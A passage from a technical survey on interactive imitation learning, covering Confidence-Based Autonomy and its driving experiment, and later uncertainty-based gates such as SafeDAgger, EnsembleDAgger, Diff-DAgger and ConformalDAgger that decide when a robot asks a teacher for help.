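Asking about conflicts helped in every game, even when the teacher was as unreliable as before. Repeated answers help because correct ones gradually outnumber mistakes. With two possible actions and a teacher who is right 60% of the time, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 answers 85% of the time. But the share of answers that agree stays near 60%, so a CBA agent with a threshold of 0.63 would keep asking long after the right action was clear.

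Celemin and Kober's simulated teacher treated only one action as right in each state, so their tests didn't include states with several right actions. In Chernova's experiment, the conflicts came mainly from states like these, where the choice between actions was harmless. Neither method had to distinguish such states from those with only one right action, but a real task may contain both.

When an agent is unsure which action to take, a gate can check whether the choice affects the outcome. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* proposes a gate that asks the teacher only when it predicts that the agent won't make enough progress towards its goal. In the grid world, where every route succeeds, this was the only gate tested that learned to stop asking with every type of teacher. In the tiger task, it should keep asking, because random choices often fail.

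The progress-based gate had a smaller advantage when agents had to follow written directions through realistic buildings. When the teacher chose randomly among good actions instead of always giving the same one, the gate's request rate rose from 27.8% to 29.6% of steps. The rate rose from 30.5% to 38.9% for a gate based on uncertainty, but only from 29.0% to 31.1% for one that predicted the agent's errors, which had about the same success rate as the progress-based gate. The progress-based gate also needs the teacher to report the distance to the goal, and its training must include failures for it to learn which choices matter.

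A less demanding safeguard for CBA would be to have the teacher approve each new option class before the agent uses it. Chernova's example policies had at most four option classes, so this would take only a few questions. The program would need to store the answers, because the option classes are rebuilt at every update.

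## Correcting confident mistakes, and the driving experiment

CBA's gate can't stop a wrong action that the classifier chooses with high confidence in a state close to earlier demonstrations. Chernova and Veloso attribute most of these mistakes to over-generalisation, in which the classifier extends an action to states where the teacher would have done something else. Suppose the teacher has often driven straight on with the next car 15 units ahead, but has never shown the agent that it should change lanes at 12. If the distance threshold is above 3 and all the nearby demonstrations are "forward", the agent will pass both the confidence and distance tests and drive on.

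An agent that is confident in a wrong action won't request a demonstration, so the teacher has to notice the mistake. Corrective Demonstration, the other half of CBA, lets the teacher specify the action the agent should have taken.

### How a correction enters the data

Whenever the agent acts on its own, it stores the state in which it made the decision, s_c. While the action is running, it checks at every timestep whether the teacher has selected another one, a_c. In the loop given earlier, the first line below comes after line 10, and the rest replace lines 19 and 20:

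```
        s_c ← s

    otherwise, if the agent chose the running action:
      a_c ← the teacher's action, if one has arrived
      if a_c has arrived:
        add the pair (s_c, a_c) to T
        retrain the classifier on T
        recalculate τ_conf and τ_dist
```

The stored state matters because the teacher usually sees a mistake only after it has begun to take effect. In the example, the car in front may be 10 units away by the time the teacher presses "left". If the software paired "left" with the current state, the agent would learn to change lanes at 10 units, perhaps too late. With the stored state, it learns to change lanes at 12 units.

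The wrong action normally runs to its end. Chernova explains that interrupting it could leave a robot unstable or unsafe, for example if a walking robot stopped with one foot in the air. If interrupting is safe, she allows the correction to stop the action early. Otherwise, the correction affects only later decisions, and the agent has to continue from the state the mistake left it in.

The teacher also has to correct mistakes quickly. The agent stores only one state, s_c, and replaces it when it next acts on its own, so a late correction can attach to the wrong decision. This also means the teacher can't correct earlier decisions. If the agent moves into a lane where slower cars then box it in, the error was the lane change, but by the time the trouble is obvious, s_c may be a state in which every action leads to a collision.

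One correction may not be enough to change the agent's behaviour, because twenty nearby demonstrations of "forward" can outweigh a single "left". The correction can also raise the confidence threshold if it is placed in the test set and the classifier still gets it wrong. In the earlier example, the errors at one boundary had confidences of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.72, and their average set the threshold at 0.63. Another error at 0.90 would raise the threshold to 0.70. The agent would then be more cautious at this boundary, but it would still repeat the mistake made at 0.90. Further corrections may produce enough conflict in the data for the agent to start asking for help there.

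In the driving experiment, the software retrained the policy only after every ten new demonstrations, so the agent could also repeat a mistake before the correction had any effect.

The agent's requests and the teacher's corrections both occur in states that the agent reaches under its own policy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that CBA therefore tries to learn from the kinds of states the agent will meet in use. DAgger has the same aim, but a CBA teacher labels only the states where the agent asks for a demonstration or the teacher sees a mistake.

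### Corrections compared with penalties

A correction gives the agent the right action immediately, but many systems that learn from human feedback use penalties, which only mark an action as bad. A driving agent penalized for "forward" still has to choose between "left" and "right". With n actions, of which only one is right, an agent that tries the remaining actions in random order after a penalty will make (n − 2)/2 further mistakes on average before finding the right one. That is half a mistake with three actions and one and a half with five.

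A correction also specifies the state it applies to. A penalty for a collision, by contrast, leaves the agent to work out which of its recent actions caused the collision.

Penalties are easier for the teacher in one respect. Anyone can see that two cars have touched, but correcting the agent requires knowing what it should have done. Chernova and Veloso say corrections are more effective, but their driving experiment didn't include a penalty-based method.

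In learning from demonstration, the teacher more usually watches the agent, guesses what it is missing and demonstrates that. Chernova points out that the teacher must then recreate the situation in which the agent went wrong. This can be difficult with noisy sensors and moving surroundings, especially if the situation is rare.

### The highway task

In the driving experiment, the agent's car travels at 60 miles per hour among cars going 20 to 40. It can't brake, so it has to weave between them, and it may overtake on the shoulder on either side of the road. The three actions and the four-number state are as described earlier, but the simulator adds noise to the distances.

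The teacher drove with a keyboard. A new agent would have asked for help almost constantly, so training began with about a minute of uninterrupted driving by the teacher, which produced 300 demonstrations. All the methods started from this same set. Chernova and Veloso then compared five ways of choosing the rest:

- **Teacher-chosen:** The teacher alternated between watching the agent and giving demonstrations that she thought would help. She couldn't see its confidence or correct an action it had already taken.
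- **One threshold:** The agent used Confident Execution with a fixed confidence threshold. Chernova and Veloso tried several values and reported the best.
- **Several thresholds:** The agent used Confident Execution with an automatically calculated threshold for each decision boundary.
- **Corrections only:** The agent always acted by itself, and the teacher corrected collisions, poor choices of lane and rapid swerving between lanes.
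- **Full CBA:** The agent asked for help as in the "several thresholds" method, and the teacher could also correct it.

After every 100 demonstrations, the agent drove on a test road for 1,000 timesteps, or 200 seconds at the simulator's normal five frames per second. The traffic on this road was the same each time and did not appear in training, where traffic was random.

Since the goal was imitation, there was no official score. Chernova and Veloso compared the time the agent spent in each lane with the teacher's own pattern. They also measured the collision rate, the percentage of timesteps in which the agent's car was touching another car. Driving straight through every car in the middle lane would give a rate of 30%. The teacher's rate was 0%.

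### What the five methods achieved

| Method | Total demonstrations | After the first 300 | Final collision rate | Training ended when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-chosen | 1,300 | 1,000 | 2.7% | The teacher saw little further improvement |
| One threshold | 1,008 | 708 | 3.8% | The agent stopped asking |
| Several thresholds | 504 | 204 | 1.9% | The agent stopped asking |
| Corrections only | 547 | 247 | 0% | The agent needed no more corrections |
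| Full CBA | 703 | 403 | 0% | The agent stopped asking and had no collisions |

All five methods ended with lane choices similar to the teacher's. The demonstration totals appear to include the 300 that every method started with, which makes the differences between methods look smaller than they were. After those 300, the agent with several thresholds needed less than a third as many demonstrations as the agent with one threshold.

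The teacher's own choices were the least efficient, and the agent's progress was erratic. After 500 demonstrations, the agent mostly drove on the empty left shoulder and had few collisions. After 600, it had moved to the centre lane without learning to avoid other cars, and its collision rate was 38.8%, worse than always driving straight. Its behaviour settled only after about 1,100 demonstrations. The teacher also struggled to judge when to stop because she had no information about the agent's confidence.

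With a single threshold, the agent drove much like the teacher after 700 demonstrations, but it asked for about 300 more before it was confident everywhere. The extra demonstrations did not eliminate its collisions.

With each of the first three methods, the agent still had a few collisions, typically because it merged too close to another car and touched its bumper. A gate has trouble with this kind of mistake because a gap that is slightly too small looks much like one that is just large enough, particularly when the distance readings are noisy. The state is therefore close to demonstrations of safe merging, and the classifier may be confident. Choosing demonstrations in advance didn't solve the problem either, because by the time the teacher saw a collision, the agent had already made the decision that caused it. Corrections let her supply the right action for that earlier decision.

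The small differences between collision rates are less informative. On a run of 1,000 timesteps, rates of 1.9% and 2.7% mean 19 and 27 timesteps in contact with another car. One long scrape could account for the difference of eight timesteps, or 1.6 seconds at normal speed.

The two results of 0% also have some uncertainty. An agent that collided at random, once every ten minutes on average, would still have about a 72% chance of getting through 200 seconds without a collision. The stopping rules also favoured these two methods, because the teacher continued training until she saw no more mistakes, whereas training with the two Confident Execution methods ended when the agent was confident, even if it was still hitting other cars. But the test road was separate from the training traffic, so the stopping rule alone does not explain the zeros.

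### More demonstrations or more collisions

The corrections-only agent needed 156 fewer demonstrations than full CBA to reach the same final collision rate. Chernova and Veloso explain that many of CBA's requests only raised the agent's confidence in actions it would have chosen correctly anyway. They acknowledge that letting the agent make mistakes and correcting them may be best if the only aims are a good final policy and few demonstrations.

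The drawback of the corrections-only agent was that it collided more often during training, 278 times compared with 188 for the CBA agent. CBA therefore avoided 90 collisions but needed 156 more demonstrations, or about 1.7 per collision avoided. The extra demonstrations are worthwhile if a collision damages a robot, but perhaps not if it only resets a simulator.

Requests made up 83% of CBA's demonstrations. This figure seems to include the initial 300, which Chernova and Veloso count with the requests in their timeline. If so, the agent made about 283 further requests and the teacher made about 120 corrections, so requests were about 70% of the demonstrations after the common start. The corrections-only teacher made 247 corrections, so on these figures the 283 requests saved the CBA teacher about 127.

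The balance between requests and corrections shifted toward corrections over the training session of about an hour and a half. Most requests came in the first few minutes, when nearly everything was new to the agent, and they prevented many mistakes the teacher would otherwise have had to correct. Of the last 100 demonstrations, 73% were corrections. By then, the agent was confident almost everywhere and drove much like the teacher, but it still had occasional collisions that requests did not prevent.

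Corrections only is equivalent to CBA with thresholds so lenient that the agent never requests a demonstration. Chernova and Veloso suggest that users could therefore adjust the thresholds to choose their own balance between requests and mistakes. They tested only the two settings in the table, so the experiment doesn't show what happens between those settings or with stricter thresholds.

The number of demonstrations is also a poor measure of the teacher's effort. The teacher can respond to requests when the agent makes them, but has to watch constantly to correct mistakes. Chernova and Veloso cite this as a drawback of the corrections-only method, but the teacher also had to keep watching under full CBA, where she had fewer mistakes to correct.

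### Limits of the experiment

The only teacher was one of the authors. She understood the algorithm and the simulator better than an ordinary user would, which probably helped her make accurate and timely corrections. The same knowledge should have helped her choose demonstrations in advance, yet that method still needed the most demonstrations. The effect of a less experienced teacher on the comparison between corrections only and full CBA is harder to predict.

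The simulator paused whenever the agent asked for help, so traffic did not move while the agent waited. In real traffic, an agent travelling 20 to 40 miles per hour faster than the car ahead would close the gap by 18 to 36 metres during a two-second wait. Some requests would come too late to prevent a collision, and the delay might cause other collisions.

Chernova and Veloso also slowed the simulator from five frames per second to two while the teacher was making corrections, so the agent's car appeared to move at 24 miles per hour instead of 60. The continuous session produced about five demonstrations a second, which suggests that each action lasted only one frame. At normal speed, the teacher would have had a fifth of a second to correct an action before the agent began another, which is less time than most people need to notice a mistake and press a key. Even the slower speed allowed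 only half a second. The experiment therefore shows that accurate corrections are useful, but not that people can make them at driving speed.

The totals of 278 and 188 collisions are only roughly comparable, because they also depend on how long each agent drove during training. On the test road, the experiment measured collisions by timesteps in contact. If the training totals use the same unit, one long scrape could count as several collisions. Chernova and Veloso also report only one learning curve per method, and different random traffic might have changed the totals considerably. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because an agent that asks for help takes fewer actions under a poor policy.

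There were still 188 collisions with the gate on. The teacher had none in her own test drive, so most of them probably came from actions that had passed both of the agent's tests. The gate reduced mistakes during training, but the agent still needed to be able to make some.

### Tests by other researchers

CBA has had a lasting influence on research. *ASkDAgger* (2025) calls it seminal and discusses it alongside later versions of DAgger in which the agent asks for help when it is uncertain or at risk. Far fewer researchers have tested the algorithm itself, and most of those changed it or left part of it out.

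Munoz, Ozgelen and Sklar (2011), in *Learning from Demonstration in Spatial Exploration*, used a simplified version of Confident Execution to teach a Sony AIBO to explore a maze. The work was an early step towards using demonstrations in HRTeam, their system for teams of people and robots. The robot had a fixed confidence threshold of 0.93. It measured the distance to the nearest obstacle rather than to the nearest demonstration, and kept walking unless something was within 1.5 metres ahead, when it consulted its policy. The teacher answered requests by choosing forward, left or right.

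In the first set of trials, the robot learned to avoid objects closer than 40 cm and explored the maze without hitting a wall. In the second, Munoz and colleagues tried to make it avoid objects from further away. The robot sometimes mistook the floor for a wall, took the wrong action and crashed. A confidence gate offers little protection here, because a false reading can look like a familiar state. The trials were preliminary, and Munoz and colleagues report no collision counts or comparison with another method.

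A later HRTeam demonstration by Sklar, Parsons and colleagues included collision avoidance taught by a human trainer, but its abstract doesn't name the learning algorithm.

In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) report the most demanding test, with programs as teachers and a simple linear classifier for every method. They describe a version of CBA that asked for help when its confidence fell below an automatic threshold. They mention neither the distance test nor corrections, so the results apply to only part of the algorithm.

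Judah and colleagues included a version of the highway with 68 features instead of four among their tasks. They ran 100 training trials of up to 500 requests each and scored the policies on 500 test drives. Asking the teacher about randomly chosen states worked better than CBA. They explain that almost any state on this highway provides useful training data. In tasks such as balancing a bicycle, random questions did badly because they were often about a bicycle that had already fallen over. CBA did much better there and eventually came close to the best possible performance.

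A real robot can ask only about its current state, so it cannot use random questions or Judah and colleagues' own method, which performed best overall. That method runs several versions of the current policy in a simulator, collects the states they visit, and asks about one that is common and on which the versions disagree. Judah and colleagues say that a learner without a simulator it can reset might have to resemble CBA.

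CBA's more serious weakness was that it sometimes stopped asking the teacher too early. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a moving cart, it learned quickly but ended up with a mediocre policy. It had the same problem when learning which letters of a word to stress. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012), an earlier paper by three of the same authors, reports that this happened in all five trials of the stress task. They tried other ways of adjusting the thresholds but found none that worked well across their tasks.

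Judah and colleagues had given each method only the minimum data that the classifier needed to start. When they gave CBA more initial data, it improved in every task. This may be because CBA's confidence threshold falls to zero when a small test set happens to contain no errors. Chernova and Veloso's driving agent began with 300 demonstrations, 43% of its eventual total, so their experiment hardly tested this weakness. Judah and colleagues' version of CBA also had no teacher to make corrections, which might have repaired some of the damage.

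Non-experts have also taught a robot with CBA, in a study described by Suay (2016) and co-authored by Chernova. Only six of the 31 participants considered themselves experts in robotics. Each participant spent ten minutes teaching a small humanoid robot, the Nao, with each of three methods. The robot sat at a table where toy insects crawled about. It had to pick up an insect directly in front of it, sweep in one off to the side, and wait otherwise.

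CBA gave the best average accuracy for picking up and sweeping. Another method, in which participants moved the robot's arms by hand, was better for waiting, but the robot waited by default if nobody had taught it to do anything else. The third method used rewards and penalties, and participants could also narrow the robot's choice of actions. Even its best policy was right in only about 22% of states. This is some evidence that naming the right action teaches faster than rewards and penalties, although the methods differed in other ways.

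Participants were not very good at judging what the robot had learned. With CBA, the correlation between their ratings and the policy's accuracy was only 0.39, and it was lower with the other methods. This is a problem for Corrective Demonstration, which relies on the teacher to notice mistakes.

The insects kept moving while the robot asked for help, a condition the driving experiment had avoided. A correction had to arrive before the robot began its next action. Picking up took about nine seconds and sweeping about five, but waiting took only one. The software added short pauses to give participants more time, but they experienced the pauses as lag. Several participants still responded too late, so the software attached their corrections to the wrong states, which corrupted the training data.

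## Uncertainty and predicted disagreement in neural-network policies

CBA's confidence test needs a classifier, but a neural network that drives from camera images usually outputs a steering angle, which can be any number within a range. A network trained only to match the teacher's angle outputs no confidence estimate. CBA also can't set thresholds from past errors until someone decides how large a difference counts as an error, because a predicted angle almost never equals the teacher's exactly.

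Images also make the distance test unreliable, as explained earlier. And many policies output several future steps at once, such as the next 16 positions of a robot's hand, so the gate has to evaluate the whole sequence.

### Predicting whether the teacher would disagree

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, added a second network to DAgger that predicts whether the teacher would steer differently. They call the method SafeDAgger. It measures the deviation between agent and teacher as

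ε = (agent's steering angle − teacher's steering angle)²

with angles on a scale from −1 to 1. A state counts as unsafe if ε is above a threshold τ. Zhang and Cho set τ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a difference of 0.05 in the angle. This made just over a fifth of the initial training examples unsafe.

The second network learns from states where the teacher's action is known. It takes in the policy's compressed description of the camera image and outputs the probability that the policy's steering is within the threshold of the teacher's. After training, it makes this prediction without the teacher's action. The policy drives while the network predicts agreement, and the teacher drives otherwise. Only the states that the network flags as unsafe are added to the training data, and both networks train again after each round.

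Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The teacher was a program with access to the exact positions of the other cars. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations drove poorly by itself, but it completed the test laps perfectly with the second network as a gate. With the gate, the teacher drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic.

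After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy also drove perfectly without the teacher for up to three laps per track. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly, although it trained on the same number of new examples, picked at random from the states it visited. SafeDAgger's advantage therefore came from which states the gate selected.

The gate can miss dangerous situations because of how it defines "unsafe". ε ignores the brake, so an agent that fails to brake behind a stationary car counts as safe if the teacher would also have steered straight. The second network also can't react to anything missing from the policy's description of the image. Zhang and Cho expect the second network to generalise better than the policy because its task is simpler. In their sample images, it mostly flagged other cars and the start of sharp curves.

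Human teachers also need some warning. In one additional run, the network predicted deviations one second ahead with similar results, but a second is very little time for someone who isn't already watching the road.

### Disagreement among several networks

A fixed limit on deviation is too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall, as Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, point out. Their method also checks whether the state is familiar. It trains several networks on the same demonstrations, each from different random starting weights. Near the demonstrations they learn similar actions, but elsewhere nothing forces them to agree. The agent acts only if it meets two conditions:

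- **Doubt rule:** the variance of the networks' actions is at most χ.
- **Discrepancy rule:** the squared difference between their mean action and the teacher's action is at most τ.

An invented example shows why the doubt rule matters. In both rows, the teacher would steer at 0.10.

| State | Steering angles from five networks | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |
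| Unfamiliar | −0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The discrepancy rule accepts both states, even though the agent's action matches the teacher's only by chance in the second. A doubt rule with χ = 0.01 would stop the agent in the second state.

Menda and colleagues found the same effect with a simulated pendulum. They adjusted the two rules so that each let the agent act in the same share of all possible states. The doubt rule let it act in states close to the training data, while the discrepancy rule let it act in scattered states, some of them dangerous, where agent and teacher happened to agree.

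In a second test, with a simulated running robot, the doubt rule alone trained better policies than the discrepancy rule alone for the same loss of performance during training. Combining the rules always improved performance during training, but it improved the trained policy at only one of the five settings tested, and slightly.

This comparison needs the teacher's action at every step. Menda and colleagues suggest that the agent could skip the comparison when the doubt rule has already failed, but the teacher must act in that case anyway, so this saves no work. EnsembleDAgger protects the agent but doesn't reduce the teacher's work, and Menda and colleagues weren't trying to reduce the number of queries. Dropping the discrepancy rule would leave a gate more like CBA's.

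Using uncertainty as a sign of danger assumes that the teacher stays well away from hazards, so that familiar states are mostly safe. This assumption fails when a robot must pass through a narrow doorway on every run, because the doorway is both familiar and risky. The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong action, since they all learn from the same data.

Training several networks takes a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout takes less because it uses only one network. It repeats the network's prediction with different parts randomly switched off and measures how much the results vary. *VR-DAgger* (2026) applies this to failed runs, using the three moments with the highest variance to select short clips for a teacher to correct. The teacher doesn't have to watch whole runs, but the corrections come too late to prevent those failures.

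### Blending actions instead of switching

Switching can destabilise a moving robot because its commands may jump when control changes hands. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, replaces EnsembleDAgger's switch with a blend of the proposed actions. For each part of the movement, the robot carries out the value c that minimises

w₁|a₁ − c|^p + … + w_K|a_K − c|^p + w_T|a_T − c|^p

where a₁ to a_K are the networks' proposals, a_T is the teacher's action and the w's are weights. With p = 2, c is the weighted average. As p approaches 1, it becomes the weighted median, which outliers affect less. The software chooses p from the way the proposals are distributed. The teacher's weight grows as the networks' proposals move away from the teacher's action, so the teacher gains influence gradually.

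During training, CubeDAgger also keeps the networks' proposals within a set distance of the teacher's action but stops them from becoming identical, so their spread remains useful. It also adds slowly varying noise to the proposals, which takes the robot into a wider range of states.

In three simulated tasks, EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy bound performed badly during data collection. With a tight bound, it performed well during collection, but the trained policies were less robust to disturbances. CubeDAgger mostly stayed within the teacher's normal range during collection and produced policies at least as robust as those from the loose bound.

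Kobayashi also had a person teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. With EnsembleDAgger, the agent took control too early. The teacher made exaggerated movements to trigger the discrepancy rule and regain control, and the sudden switches drove the robot into walls. Kobayashi stopped after one trial. With CubeDAgger, the teacher completed three 30-minute trials, and the robot missed two of 270 balls during training. The final policies picked up all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

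The teacher still has to steer constantly, so CubeDAgger saves even less effort than a gate that requests help only occasionally. Blending can also turn two good actions into a bad one. If the networks steer left around a post at −0.2 and the teacher steers right at 0.2, an equal blend is 0 and the robot goes straight into the post. None of Kobayashi's tests was designed around such a choice.

### Diffusion policies and denoising loss

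Diffusion policies avoid this averaging. Training adds a known amount of random noise to a demonstrated action, and a network learns to predict the noise from the noisy action and the camera images. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time until a usable action remains. Different starting noise can lead to different actions, so the same policy can go left on one run and right on another.

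In Diff-DAgger, Lee and colleagues reuse the training error as a measure of doubt. In its simplest form, the error for an observation o and a planned action a is the average of

‖ε − network(o, √k·a + √(1 − k)·ε, k)‖²

over many samples of random noise ε and many noise levels. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the action remains. Lee and colleagues train their network to predict a mixture of noise and action instead, but the principle is the same. At each decision, the agent:

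1. generates a plan from the current camera images;
2. adds fresh noise to the plan 512 times and measures how well the network removes it;
3. compares the average error with the errors on the training data;
4. asks for help if the error is above a high percentile, usually the 99th, for one or two decisions in a row.

A plan to go left should resemble the demonstrations that went left, so the network can denoise it well even if other demonstrations went right. Ensemble variance lacks this advantage, as explained earlier.

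Requiring two high errors in a row reduces false alarms, but the benefit is limited because consecutive camera images are similar and their errors tend to rise together.

Lee and colleagues trained policies to succeed about half the time, then ran each one 100 times without help and recorded whether the gate would have triggered a request for help. The table compares Diff-DAgger with a version of EnsembleDAgger that uses only the variance across five policies.

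| Task | Failed runs flagged: Diff-DAgger | Failed runs flagged: ensemble | Successful runs not flagged: Diff-DAgger | Successful runs not flagged: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 88% | 81% | 77% | 31% |
| Pushing, one teacher | 83% | 100% | 92% | 11% |
| Pushing, two teachers | 100% | 29% | 52% | 90% |
| Plugging in a charger | 68% | 22% | 82% | 27% |

The ensemble's figures for the charger are doubtful, because Lee and colleagues also report an accuracy of 37%, and accuracy can't be higher than both of the rates in the table.

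In the pushing task, one teacher preferred to turn the object clockwise and the other anticlockwise. When trained on data from both teachers, the ensemble requested demonstrations too rarely. Lee and colleagues suggest that the diverging plans raised the variance throughout the training data, making a threshold based on that variance too high to detect real trouble.

Diff-DAgger also trained better policies from the same number of demonstrations. With camera images, its charger policy succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 49% for behavioural cloning and 37% for the ensemble. The ensemble did worse than cloning in seven of eight simulated comparisons, so a poor gate can produce worse policies than ordinary demonstrations do. On real robots, Diff-DAgger succeeded in 16 of 20 runs at stacking and 19 of 20 at loading a toaster, compared with 12 and 16 for cloning.

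### When the choice itself is a reason to ask

Diff-DAgger's tolerance of several good actions is a weakness when the user wants only one of them. Suppose demonstrations show a robot opening any of three drawers. A plan to open the bottom drawer has a low denoising loss, and so looks normal, even if the user wants the top one.

He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, therefore count a choice between different actions as uncertainty. Their method needs a diffusion policy that outputs the target position of the robot's hand. The software samples positions around the hand and asks the network which noise it would remove from each. The answers form a field of arrows that relate to where the policy wants the hand to go. The software fits several mixtures of Gaussians to the arrows, with different numbers of modes (groups of arrows with a similar direction), and keeps the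 best fit. The score is

U = D + αV

where D is the average of 1 − cos θ over all pairs of modes, θ is the angle between two modes' mean arrows, V is the variance within the modes and α is a small constant. Two modes that point the same way give D = 0, two at right angles give 1, and two in opposite directions give 2. V covers states with only one mode, where the policy may still be vague about the exact position.

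He and colleagues choose the number of modes by likelihood. This may be a problem because extra Gaussians can only improve the fit, so the criterion tends to favour more modes than the data justify.

The agent asks for help when U is above the 95th percentile of its values on held-out data, and the teacher then takes over for a few steps. He and colleagues measured how many steps of help each method needed to complete every simulated run:

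| Task | He and colleagues' score | Diff-DAgger | Length of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting unfamiliar objects | 16.9 | 30.2 | 76.6 |
| Stacking cups | 5.4 | 32.0 | 147.8 |
| Opening the right drawer | 8.0 | 16.0 | 114.8 |

In the drawer task, the policy never opened the top drawer when run autonomously, although a third of its demonstrations opened that drawer. With the gate added, the gate triggered a request for help as the policy was about to commit to a drawer, and the policy finished autonomously once the teacher had moved the hand towards the right one.

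The variance of the policy's final actions was a poor substitute. When the robot stacked cups, the variance was highest as the hand approached the first cup, which the robot could pick up without help, and low during the critical step of placing one cup inside the other.

The value of α hardly mattered, but the size of the sampled area did. In a test of training on the teacher's answers, a radius of 0.05 on a normalised scale led to 20 steps of help and a success rate of 63%, while a radius of 0.01 led to 60 steps and a success rate of 46%. On four real tasks, the robot succeeded every time with help on about 8% of its steps.

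The score from He and colleagues also leads the robot to ask for help with harmless choices. In a task with a metal nut, the score was high where the demonstrations showed several ways to line up the gripper, even though more than one may have worked. Similarly, a robot facing a post on an open floor would ask which way to go around it, even though either side would work.

### Comparing networks at the same stage of an action

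Comparing an ensemble's networks before they produce a final action can also allow for several good actions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) does this with flow-matching policies. These policies turn noise into an action using a network that repeatedly outputs a velocity, the direction and speed at which the unfinished action should change.

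Let s be the progress from noise (0) to finished action (1), x the unfinished action, and v₁ and v₂ the velocities from two networks. Their disagreement is the average of

[s/(1 − s)] × ‖v₁(x) − v₂(x)‖²

over the steps. Both networks receive the same x. If x already leans left, two networks that have learned both routes should both continue left. The weight s/(1 − s) is 1 halfway through and 9 when s is 0.9, so differences count for more as the action takes shape. Averaged over all pairs of networks, the score approximates an upper limit on the reducible uncertainty defined earlier.

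Römer and colleagues report that this score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. They also used it to choose which tasks and starting positions to demonstrate next. With a fixed number of demonstrations, this raised the average success rate on three real tasks from 39% to 47%. They made these choices before a run started, so the result doesn't show how well the score would work as a gate during a run.

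In principle, the four scores should behave like this:

| Score | Familiar state, one right action | Familiar state, several demonstrated actions | Unfamiliar state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance among networks | Low | Often high | High |
| Denoising loss | Low | Low | High |
| Modes and spread | Low | High | Usually high |
| Velocity disagreement | Low | Low | High |

The post and the drawers both fall under the middle case. A robot should choose for itself at the post and ask the teacher about the drawers, but these scores don't distinguish the two situations.

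### Adjusting the gate to the teacher's answers

The gates described so far also rely on the teacher's behaviour staying the same. If a teacher who has always put a cup on the left of the table starts putting it on the right, the agent's state is still familiar, and networks trained on the old demonstrations all predict the left. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConformalDAgger, which handles such changes by updating the agent's uncertainty whenever the teacher acts.

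It uses conformal prediction, which puts an interval around a model's prediction and adjusts its width so that it contains the true answer a chosen share of the time. In the online version, the width changes after each answer. Here the prediction is the agent's action and the true answer is the teacher's. If q is the distance from the prediction to the edge of the interval, the update is

new q = q + (γ/p) × (err − α)

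where err is 1 if the teacher's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, α is the target share of misses, γ is the step size and p is the probability of seeing the teacher's action at that step. If the teacher doesn't act, q stays the same. Dividing by p makes up for missing answers. With p = 0.2, the agent sees one answer in five, and each counts five times as much.

Suppose the agent plans to move its hand to 30 cm along one axis, with q = 5 cm, α = 0.1, γ = 1 cm and p = 0.2. The interval runs from 25 to 35 cm.

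| Teacher's action | Update | New q |
|---|---|---|
| 37 cm (miss) | 5 + 5 × (1 − 0.1) | 9.5 cm |
| 33 cm (hit) | 5 + 5 × (0 − 0.1) | 4.5 cm |
| None | None | 5 cm |

A miss widens the interval by 4.5 cm on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.5 cm, so nine hits cancel one miss, which matches the target of one miss in ten. The real system tracks the upper and lower edges separately for each part of the action and varies γ according to recent errors. The agent asks for help when the combined size of its intervals exceeds a threshold that Zhao and colleagues chose by hand.

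Zhao and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches α regardless of how the data are generated. This guarantee covers the average, not any particular step, so misses could cluster where they do the most harm. It also doesn't ensure that an action inside the interval is safe, since a hand 4 cm from where the teacher would have put it may still knock over a glass.

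The guarantee is also weak for short runs. If the teacher acts at every step and γ is constant, the share of misses after T steps is within (B + γ)/(γT) of the target, where B is the largest possible error. With B = 50 cm, γ = 1 cm and T = 100, this margin is 0.51, so with a target of 10% the actual share of misses could be as high as 61%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for limited periods, and their method resets the interval at the start of each episode.

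In a test of ConformalDAgger, a simulated robot carried a cup to a goal, and the teacher switched to a new goal partway through the series of episodes. In the episode where the goal changed, ConformalDAgger's share of steps with teacher input rose from about 20% to 60%, while EnsembleDAgger's stayed near 30%. ConformalDAgger's later policies also moved closer to the teacher's new behaviour. When the teacher didn't change, or when only the robot's starting position changed, ConformalDAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger.

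A real robot arm then learned from 50 demonstrations of straight strokes to wipe a line off a whiteboard. When the teacher changed to a zigzag, the agent made many more requests and learned a clearer zigzag than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

This depended on input the agent hadn't requested. In the main simulations, the teacher had a 20% chance of acting at each step without a request, and the real robot's software asked for input at random at the same rate. Without this input, a confident agent would have had no sign that the teacher had changed. CBA has the same limitation and would depend on the teacher's corrections.

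### Comparing scores across tasks

Most of these results come from researchers who compared their own method with a few others on a handful of tasks. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot arms. The agent had mastered a set of training tasks and then faced different ones with a program as its teacher. The gate had no access to this teacher before then.

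Danesh and colleagues chose thresholds without the teacher by simulating the interaction on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained agent acted as the learner, and the fully trained agent acted as its teacher. They scored each gate by the reward it earned minus a penalty for every step of help, and combined the scores over a range of penalties.

The gates included:

- confidence scores based on the policy's action probabilities, such as the highest probability or the gap between the top two;
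- a novelty detector that measured how far a state was from the centre of the training data in a learned representation;
- random requests at a fixed rate, which the rehearsal also determined.

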